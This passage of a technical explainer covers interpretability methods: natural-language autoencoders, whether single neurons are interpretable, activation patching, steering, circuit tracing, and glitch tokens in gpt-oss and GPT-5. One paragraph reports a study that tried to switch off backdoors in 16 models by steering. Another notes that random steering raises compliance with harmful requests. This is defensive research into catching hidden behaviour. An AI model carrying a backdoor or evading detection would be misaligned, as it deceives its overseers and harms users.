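The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, since its words come from random draws: it writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

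$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average vector. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not require the description to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text and listed what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. It never saw the vectors, so the verbalizer begins by imitating another model's guesses about what such vectors contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

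The researchers checked whether the two parts were using a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the descriptions become more informative during training, using five tasks where they could tell in advance what a vector should contain. Scores rose for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A language model reading the original prompt would probably have scored well on all five tasks, so these tests show that the descriptions carry information, but not that they tell an investigator more than the prompt would.

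#### Invented detail

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA falsely wrote that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract checkable claims from such descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if the descriptions of several nearby tokens included it. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims, although deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one.

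All of this concerns claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. An investigator mostly wants claims about what the model was doing with the text, and there are no known correct answers to check those against. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it may infer things that the vector does not contain.

NLAs are therefore better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the prompt's one obvious cue. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples. Someone with only the model's weights could have formed the same hypothesis but could not have searched the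 training data to check it.

The amount of computation required also limits the method. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 high-end processors. Each vector's description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every vector at one layer for a 10,000-token transcript requires generating about 5 million tokens.

### The dispute over single neurons

SAEs rest on a theory of how models store concepts, called superposition. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, only 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but vastly more can be nearly so. A model could use these to hold more concepts than it has neurons, spreading each concept across many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things, and it would make a learned dictionary necessary. Anthropic (2023) gave the established view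 that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped find the early evidence for superposition, rejected the idea. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, and the two signs can push in opposite directions. In Anthropic's 2023 study, by contrast, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, but that model was small and had only one layer.

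Cammarata's most interesting evidence comes from an image model, InceptionV1, whose last layer once seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. After changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the layer hard to interpret, changes that added none should not have fixed it. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix several ideas started with one and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

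The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges how much it depends on judgement. Counting weak activations or defining "one thing" more strictly increases the number of loosely related uses.

Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more controlled tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model divides each MLP into many small ones, called experts, and uses a router to choose a few for each token. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass, which raised the model's average prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using a description alone, a judge model could distinguish a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's activations with simulated ones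 reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching it off.

These are good results, but random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" would pass that test even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's weather. The simulation covers strong activations, and according to the paper, some neurons do have several unrelated roles. The small rise in average loss is also less reassuring for someone studying failures, because a mistake that occurs once in 100,000 runs barely affects an average. Some of the activations that Tigges and colleagues removed could still matter to such a mistake.

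Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, $n_u w_u$, so two unrelated inputs that activate it with the same sign change the residual stream in the same direction. For example, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist.

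In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

The "John" neuron is mixed by the older test, which is based on inputs, but clean by the newer one, which is based on the neuron's effect on the output. An investigator who sees it active learns only that "John" became more likely, and must look at other neurons to find out which John.

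On 28 November, inneratom-ai (2026) published measurements from 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, noting that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from only one. inneratom-ai measured how many of its strongest neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's test had also excluded the "shared expert", a block that runs on every token. When it is included, the Goodfire model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, instead of 7.8%. These measurements challenge the claim of sparsity but do not address the claim that each neuron has one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test next.

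Part of the disagreement may be about different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression in the residual stream, where it is needed more, but not in the neurons, where interference would create too much noise. If that is right, SAEs could still be useful for the residual stream, while neurons are the natural unit inside the MLPs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons gave descriptions of a model's computation as sparse as those from SAEs, which weakens the case for training an SAE on MLP activations.

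Single neurons now look like a reasonable place to start, particularly when they are strongly active. But nobody can read 286,000 of them for one token, so an investigator would first rank them by how much each added to the logit of the wrong word, then read the top few dozen. Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularise SAEs, has moved away from trying to break models down completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) emphasises monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

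### Choosing a method and finding the tools

| Question | Method | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which next words does a middle layer favour? | Logit lens | The weights |
| Is a property that I can label present? | Linear probe | Labelled examples |
| Which concepts are active, when I have no guess? | SAE | An SAE for that model and layer |
| Which parts of the MLPs raised the wrong word? | Single neurons | The weights, and preferably neuron descriptions |
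| Can I ask about these vectors in plain words? | Activation oracle | An oracle for that model |
| What might explain this odd passage? | NLA | An NLA for that model and layer |

For the Qwen upload, it would be sensible to run the logit lens over the whole transcript, since it takes little compute, and use an NLA only on the tokens where the failure rate $f(t)$ jumps. Neurons can also serve as ready-made detectors, though Shone and Dunlap found in their companion piece that they are usually worse than trained classifiers at spotting harmful text.

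Many people will not have to train anything. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, lists SAEs for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, and another set for Gemma 4. It also offers Circuit Tracer, for following the steps of a computation, and a page for trying NLAs on open models. Karvonen and colleagues have released their code and trained oracles, Bauer and colleagues have released improved oracles, and Goodfire has an online atlas of neurons.

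A tool made for one model won't generally work on another, but it may work on a modified copy of the same model. Karvonen and colleagues applied their oracles to fine-tuned copies without retraining the oracles, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between versions, though they did not study this carefully. Someone who downloads a community variant of Gemma can first try tools made for the original. For a new architecture such as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the logit lens and probes may be the only practical tools until someone trains the others.

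## Testing whether an internal state causes the output

An investigator can read a property accurately from a model's activations even when it has no influence on what the model writes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network small enough to check by hand. It takes one number $x$, computes three hidden activations and combines them into an output $y$:

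$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

A probe on $h_1$ would recover $x$ perfectly, but $h_1$ has a weight of zero in the output, so changing it has no effect on the output. $h_3$ holds the same number and produces the whole output. To find out which of the two matters, someone has to change each one and check whether the output changes.

Large models have plenty of room for unused information like this. In GPT-2 Small, an early open-weight model from OpenAI, each MLP has 3,072 neurons, and its output matrix maps their activations to 768 numbers that are added to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations therefore have no effect on later computation.

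In preliminary experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, Akarlar (2026, *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*) found a direction in the residual stream that predicted hallucination with about 80% accuracy. But removing that direction while the model wrote did not prevent hallucinations, and the signal reappeared in later layers within two or three steps.

### Ablation and activation patching

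The crudest intervention is ablation, which means running the model again with a component's output replaced by zeros. Zero has no special meaning inside a model, so some researchers use the component's average output over many texts instead. Either way, ablation removes everything the component was contributing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". The activations represent the landmark, but also that the text is in English and that it states a fact about a location. If the model fails after an MLP is ablated, the loss of any of this information could be the reason.

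Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the activations with those from another run. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.

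The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The effect is $(2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75$. Patching moved the odds from about 7 to 1 for "Paris" to about 12 to 1 for "Rome", compared with about 55 to 1 for "Rome" in the clean run.

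A patch can also score well by damaging the model. If the damage made "Rome" and "Paris" equally likely, the logit difference would be 0 and the effect would be 0.33, even though the patch carried no information about Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately. They still prefer logit differences to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

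### Choosing the control prompt

Patching can only locate where the model processes whatever differs between the two prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre shows where the model processes the landmark. If the second prompt is instead the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching locates language processing and may not show where the model recalls the fact.

To study Gemma's accusation against Blackburn, an investigator could ask the same question about a senator for whom Gemma answers correctly, as a control. Comparing the two runs could show where in the model the name affects the answer. It would miss anything that both runs share, such as a general tendency to answer questions about accusations with a story. To find that, the investigator could keep Blackburn's name and change the question.

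Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words, so they don't have to write a second prompt. Using noise instead of replacing words can change the conclusion. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. With noise, the effect of patching MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model recalls facts. Across the variations they tried, this peak was two to five times higher with noise than with word replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it would never reach on real text, and they recommend replacing words instead.

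### Necessary and sufficient components

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. The two tests often give different results for the same component.

Suppose a model writes a false date only when two attention heads both supply the wrong year. Corrupting either head stops the error, so both are necessary, but if both are corrupted, restoring only one does not bring the error back. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one does bring the error back, but corrupting one changes nothing because the other still supplies the wrong year. An investigator who only corrupted one head at a time would then wrongly conclude that neither head causes the error.

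Restoring a single component can also be sufficient to recover an answer that depends on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to restore the answer, because that activation already reflects the earlier computation. In the extreme case, copying the entire final vector at the last token always gives an effect of 1 without showing how the model computed the answer.

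Other parts of a model can also compensate for a missing component. When researchers ablated heads in GPT-2 Small that copy a name into the answer, backup heads copied the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda report an estimate that such backups restore about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to the logit of the wrong word would lower that logit by only 0.6. This is one reason to also calculate each head's direct contribution to the logit in the original run. A large direct contribution with a small ablation effect suggests a backup.

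Some attention heads make the answer less likely, so removing them makes the model do better. A high score is therefore hard to interpret, because an explanation that includes half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may appear to account for the whole behaviour.

### Swapping activations between true and false answers

Akarlar avoided having to choose a control prompt by using the same prompt for both runs. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed each of 61 prompts 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were true and at least two were false. When asked for the capital of Myanmar, for instance, the model sometimes named Naypyidaw, which is right, and sometimes Yangon, the former capital. Other prompts contained a false premise or referred to something invented.

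Akarlar then swapped activations between true and false runs of the same prompt. Just after the first generated word, Akarlar replaced the vector at the latest token in one of the model's 28 layers and let the model continue. Akarlar ran 24 trials per layer in each direction, three for each of eight prompts.

| | Best layer | Average over layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupting a correct run | 87.5% (layer 20) | 68.5% |
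| Correcting a false run | 33.3% (layer 24) | 16.0% |

Akarlar interprets this asymmetry as evidence that hallucination is an attractor, a state that is easy for a model to enter but hard to leave. In support of this, swapping layer 20 activations at four consecutive steps corrected 33.3% of false runs, compared with 12.5% for a single step.

The best-layer figures are probably too high, because they are the largest of 28 noisy results. When Akarlar returned to layer 20 in later tests, corruption with a single-step swap succeeded in only 58% to 67% of trials. Single-step correction at that layer succeeded 5, 7 and 3 times in three tests of 24 trials each (20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5%). These results are a good reason to reproduce some of the patches and vary the random seeds, both of which are on the checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026).

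A bigger problem is that the controls cover only attempts to correct false runs. Inserting activations from a correct run of a different prompt corrected 12.5% of false runs, and rerunning the prompt without any insertion gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time. The best layer's rate of 33.3% is higher than both, but the comparison with rerunning ($p = 0.025$) is not adjusted for choosing the best of 28 layers.

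Corruption has no matching control, although it needs one more. If rerunning gives a correct answer only 10.4% of the time, nearly 90% of reruns give a false or unclassifiable one. In Akarlar's original samples for all 27 prompts, 55% of completions were false and 32% were true. A swap that merely disrupted a correct run could therefore produce a false answer more than half of the time. The asymmetry may reflect little more than how often this model gets these questions wrong. Inserting activations from an unrelated correct run into a correct run would help test this.

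The study gives tentative evidence that activations matched to the prompt can sometimes correct a false answer in one small model, and that a single swap usually fails to. It does not establish that falsehood is more stable than truth, or locate a state that determined whether the model answered Naypyidaw or Yangon. Before the first word, the two runs had identical activations, which set only the odds of each possible word, and the random draw made the runs differ. After that word, the runs contained different text, which would make their activations differ anyway. Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the split rather than its mechanism.

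### Patching a single direction

A component does many things at once, so researchers often want to patch just one direction within it, changing the activation along that direction to its value in another run and leaving the rest alone. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can make a component look important even when it plays no part in producing the model's original output.

In their small network, suppose $x = 1$ and the investigator patches in activations from a run with $x = 5$. The hidden activations in the two runs are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Patching $h_3$ gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, which matches the $x = 5$ run. Patching along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$, also gives 5. The runs differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ and the activations become $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1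 = 5$.

The patch works perfectly, although neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ affected the answer in either original run. It takes the difference between the runs from $h_1$, which is disconnected from the output, and changes the output through $h_2$, which is always zero without the patch. The patch therefore activates a pathway that is normally dormant.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The test sentence mentions that Mary and John went shopping, then breaks off just before naming the person to whom John gave some milk. The model should continue with "Mary". Patching one direction in a middle MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, yet patching the entire MLP slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream held up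 much better under the same check, going from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

Wu, Geiger and colleagues object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the check also rejects genuine directions. Applied to $h_3$, the check leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. This depends on keeping the vector at its reduced length. With rescaling to length 1, which patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 for both $h_3$ and the misleading direction. The small network therefore can't show whether the check works.

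Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result weak, because the patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to a task, so one that consistently shifts half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues would regard a solid example of a dormant pathway as a discovery about the model's latent structure. That is reasonable when studying what the model could compute, but a pathway that was dormant during a particular failure doesn't explain that failure. Patching the whole component as well is an easy way to guard against this mistake, although it would miss two signals that normally cancel out.

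Researchers can change a stored fact by adding a small correction to an MLP's output matrix, $W' = W + v s^\top$, so that the layer adds the direction $v$ in proportion to how well its neuron activations match $s$. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that such edits can succeed in layers where patching had not located the fact. This may be because the edits activate dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues show that an edit of this kind is roughly equivalent to patching one direction, which can also activate such pathways. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. For example, editing layer 10 might remove a false claim that came from another layer.

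### Steering and random directions

Steering changes the activations without a second run to copy from. To strengthen a property, the investigator adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the vector $x$. To remove it, they subtract whatever part of $x$ lies along $v$. With $v$ of length 1,

$$x' = x + \alpha v \quad \text{(add)}, \qquad x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v \quad \text{(remove)}.$$

Investigators often find $v$ by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another, such as polite replies from rude ones. They can also train $v$ or take a neuron's output vector from the weights. Shone and Dunlap found that neuron output vectors steer about as well as trained directions.

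Removing an internal state is a more useful test than adding one when explaining a failure. If adding a "rudeness" direction makes a chatbot insult people, the direction can cause insults, but the chatbot's original insult may have had another cause. If removing the direction from the original run prevents the insult, the direction probably played some part in it.

Either result needs a comparison with random directions of the same length, because any large enough change to a model's activations disturbs the model. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction can raise the rate at which models comply with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. A researcher who added only a "compliance" direction and saw a similar rise might think they had found the cause. Researchers can check this by also trying 99 random directions. If the chosen direction is no different from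 a random one, it has only a one-in-100 chance of having a larger effect than all of them.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues used this comparison in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 models with backdoors, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They tried to switch the backdoors off by steering along a probe direction based on six questions from earlier Anthropic work on catching such models. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. The result fits the idea that a direction useful for detecting a state may be useless for controlling it, though the probe direction may also have been a poor match for these models.

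They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a steered model's written answers. If a backdoor disappears because the model can no longer write properly, that is little evidence that the steered internal state caused the backdoor behaviour. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, note that researchers seldom test whether steering changes only the property they intended, especially whether it also changes closely related behaviour.

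Even a direction that passes these tests may not represent the concept in its label. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also made two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. He designed these vectors to behave this way, and ordinary steering vectors may not. But anyone who had tested the first vector at only one strength would have confidently given it a single label.

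A weight edit can also change a behavior without showing what caused it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematical performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which tended to get stuck in loops, by rewriting parts of its MLP output matrices. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction that separates repetitive text from ordinary text, with a strength that depends on the current activations. The improvement is good evidence that this direction can affect looping, but it doesn't explain why Qwen started to loop.

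### Circuit tracing

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to map the whole route from the prompt to the wrong word, rather than testing one suspected component at a time, as in patching. Circuit tracing relies on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, by Jin and Harrasse, describes a version called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

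Software substitutes these features for the model's neurons to create a replacement model, then draws an attribution graph for one prompt. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, and as many of the most likely next tokens as it takes to cover 95% of the probability. Each link has a weight, which is how much one node contributed directly to another. For example, if a feature has an activation of 3 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to a later feature's input, the link between them has a weight of 1.5.

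The full graph is too large to read, so the software scores each node by its total influence on the output. It ignores plus and minus signs and converts the links into each node to shares. If feature B supplies 60% of the input to the wrong word and feature A supplies half of the input to B, A has a 30% influence through B. The software adds up a node's influence through all such routes to get its score, then removes low-scoring nodes. A feature that suppressed the wrong word can rank as high as one that promoted it, so an investigator has to check the signs on the remaining links.

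An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The transcoders reproduce the MLPs imperfectly, and a rare failure could depend on what they leave out. The usual method also keeps the attention proportions fixed at their values for that prompt, so the graph can show what a head moved but not why it attended to that position. To test the graph, the investigator suppresses a feature's direction in the original model and checks whether the wrong word's logit falls as predicted, then suppresses random directions as a control.

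Open-weight models suit this kind of testing because anyone can draw the attribution graph and carry out the test. If a model has no transcoders, researchers can train them with CLT-Forge, an open library from Jin and Harrasse's group. Training takes considerable compute. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the group split the training of 1.5 million features across eight graphics processors. For a large new model, patching will probably remain the more practical way to test a cause.

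## Strange outputs: undertrained tokens, the missing seahorse emoji and repeated words

Investigators can find the cause of some strange outputs in the weights before running the model. The best-known example involves " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary, which several later models reused. A model asked to repeat a token like this may write an unrelated word or gibberish, so people call them glitch tokens.

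### Tokens that training missed

Developers build the vocabulary and train the model in separate steps. The usual method for the vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes as tokens. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the merged pair as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. A username that appears often enough in the sample gets its own token. If the developer then trains the model on different text, the token stays in the vocabulary but hardly ever appears in the training text.

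Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome", an intermediate merge used to build " TheNitromeFan". The tokenizer uses the longer token whenever the full name occurs, so the fragment rarely appears on its own.

A token's row in the embedding matrix starts out as random numbers. If the token hardly occurs in training, the row never comes to encode what the token means. The residual stream at that token's position then starts with almost no information about the token, so the model bases its continuation on the rest of the prompt.

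Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned the search for such tokens into a routine that works on most open-weight models. If a model has separate matrices for input and output, they measure the length of each input row (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay rate $\lambda$, a row whose token never occurs ends up after $n$ steps with

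$$\text{length} = (1 - \eta\lambda)^n \times \text{starting length}.$$

With $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, weight decay shrinks the row to about 5% of its starting length over 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, the row keeps its starting length, which is usually also small.

Some models use one matrix for both jobs, and then every row changes at every step, because the model also uses the row to compute the token's logit. Training keeps pushing down the logits of tokens that are never the right answer. It pushes all of their rows in much the same way, so they end up pointing in nearly the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens that they know to be unused, call the result $u$, and compute each row's cosine distance from it:

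$$d_i = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot u}{\lVert e_i \rVert\,\lVert u \rVert}.$$

A distance near zero means that row $e_i$ points the same way as the unused rows.

Because an unusual row doesn't prove that the model mishandles the token, Land and Bartolo tested the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious rows. They put each token into repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next, and counted it as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. For OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public, they also ran this test on the whole vocabulary. It confirmed 191 of 49,575 tokens, 175 of which were in the top 2%. The row measurements also closely tracked how often each token occurred in OLMo's training data, including for common tokens.

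GPT-NeoX 20B trained on the same text its developers had used to build its vocabulary, and only 10 of its tokens failed the check. OLMo reused that vocabulary but trained on other text, which is probably why it has so many more undertrained tokens. Among models with larger vocabularies, Llama 3 8B had 556 confirmed undertrained tokens and Gemma 2B had 3,161.

The final check is simple enough to run by hand. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes a version for two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which the system prompt tells the model to repeat the string and output nothing else. The models sometimes treated the token " Nameeee" as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

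### From gpt-oss to GPT-5

GPT-5 is closed, but it has the same vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens as gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Researchers can therefore use odd rows in gpt-oss's embedding matrix to choose which tokens to try on GPT-5.

A histogram of gpt-oss's row lengths has a small separate peak of about 936 tokens near 2. These are mostly placeholders that OpenAI reserved for special purposes, along with some single bytes that rarely or never stand alone in text. The longest English rows belong to tokens such as " accordingly" (247) and " code" (244). The longest rows in other scripts, at roughly 195 to 214, include rows for words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, and for Chinese phrases that advertise lotteries and pornographic websites.

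GPT-5 mishandles some of these tokens. When a user asked it to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The two meanings are close, so GPT-5 seems to have learned roughly what the token means but not how to write it.

A larger test used the Chinese tokens with the longest rows. GPT-5 had to translate each one and name its language, with four attempts per token. Of the 49 tokens with published results, it got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Anthropic's Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, so the phrases themselves are not hard to translate. GPT-5 receives a token as an ID number without its spelling, so it could hardly translate one consistently unless the token had appeared in its training data. The 18 successes are therefore good evidence that GPT-5 was trained on those phrases.

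It's much less clear how the phrases got into the training data. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, hosts spam pages containing such phrases and also lists of phrases for content filters to block. The models' scores rose with the number of GitHub search results for a phrase (a rank correlation of 0.448), though a phrase that is common on GitHub may be common elsewhere too. OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 on these blocklists without including any pages from pornographic sites. The 19 failures don't show that those phrases were absent from the training data, because a phrase that appears only in a list has little context from which a model could learn its meaning.

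The lengths of the short rows alone can't show how many steps OpenAI trained for. The suggestion that they could relies on weight decay, which shrinks an unused row by a fixed proportion each step. But many developers exempt embeddings from weight decay, and OpenAI has not published its settings. The histogram can't show whether decay was applied, because decay shrinks the average length and the spread of lengths by the same factor. Rows that started near 2 and never changed would look the same as rows that started near 20 and lost 90% of their length.

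The long rows are also puzzling, because rare spam phrases have rows nearly as long as the one for " code". Row length therefore doesn't simply reflect how often a token occurs. In gpt-oss, a very short row is a good sign that a token is unused, but a long row is little help in judging how common a token is. The GPT-5 result came mostly from the prompts, with gpt-oss's weights used to narrow 200,000 tokens to a list short enough to test.

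### The seahorse emoji

Ordinary tokens can also produce strange outputs. When asked about the seahorse emoji, ChatGPT responded with a string of wrong animals and retractions. Vogel investigated this in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) using the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer's vector as if it came from the final layer. According to Spicker's *The Model Has No Seahorse* (2026), Vogel found that the late layers build up something like "seahorse" plus "emoji".

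Combining "seahorse" with "emoji" would work if the emoji existed, just as "horse" plus "emoji" leads to the horse emoji. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces an explanation, credited to Brian Huang, of what happens instead. The unembedding matrix compares the model's final vector with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. No token matches "seahorse emoji", so the model outputs one with a nearby vector.

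In a toy model, each vector has three numbers, which stand for "sea creature", "horse" and "emoji", and the final vector is $(3, 2, 3)$. Each token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final vector.

| Token | Vector | Logit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tropical fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 | 56% |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 | 21% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 | 21% |
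| Laughing face emoji | (0, 0, 1) | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | 3% |

A seahorse emoji with the vector $(1, 1, 1)$ would have a logit of 8 and about 80% of the probability. Without it, the softmax divides all the probability among the tokens that exist, and the fish gets the largest share.

Spicker writes that a model outputs the substitute with the same confidence as a true match. The toy model doesn't support this claim, because it gives the fish a probability of 56%, while the seahorse would have got 80% if its emoji existed. Anyone could measure whether an open model's probabilities also drop when the emoji is missing.

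Unicode, the standard that gives every character its code, does not include a seahorse emoji, so no sequence of bytes would display one. Spicker blames a gap in the model's vocabulary, but a model can write an emoji that has no token of its own. In real vocabularies, many emoji take several tokens, each standing for one or more bytes.

Once the model has written a fish emoji in place of a seahorse, a correction is a likely continuation. After the correction, the model tries again, presumably builds much the same vector, and outputs another emoji close to that vector.

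None of this explains why the model says that the emoji exists. Vogel guesses that the training data may include posts by the many people who wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, or that the model may have generalised from the other sea animals that have emojis. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether the emoji exists has got a fact wrong, though Spicker maintains that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and that only its output fails.

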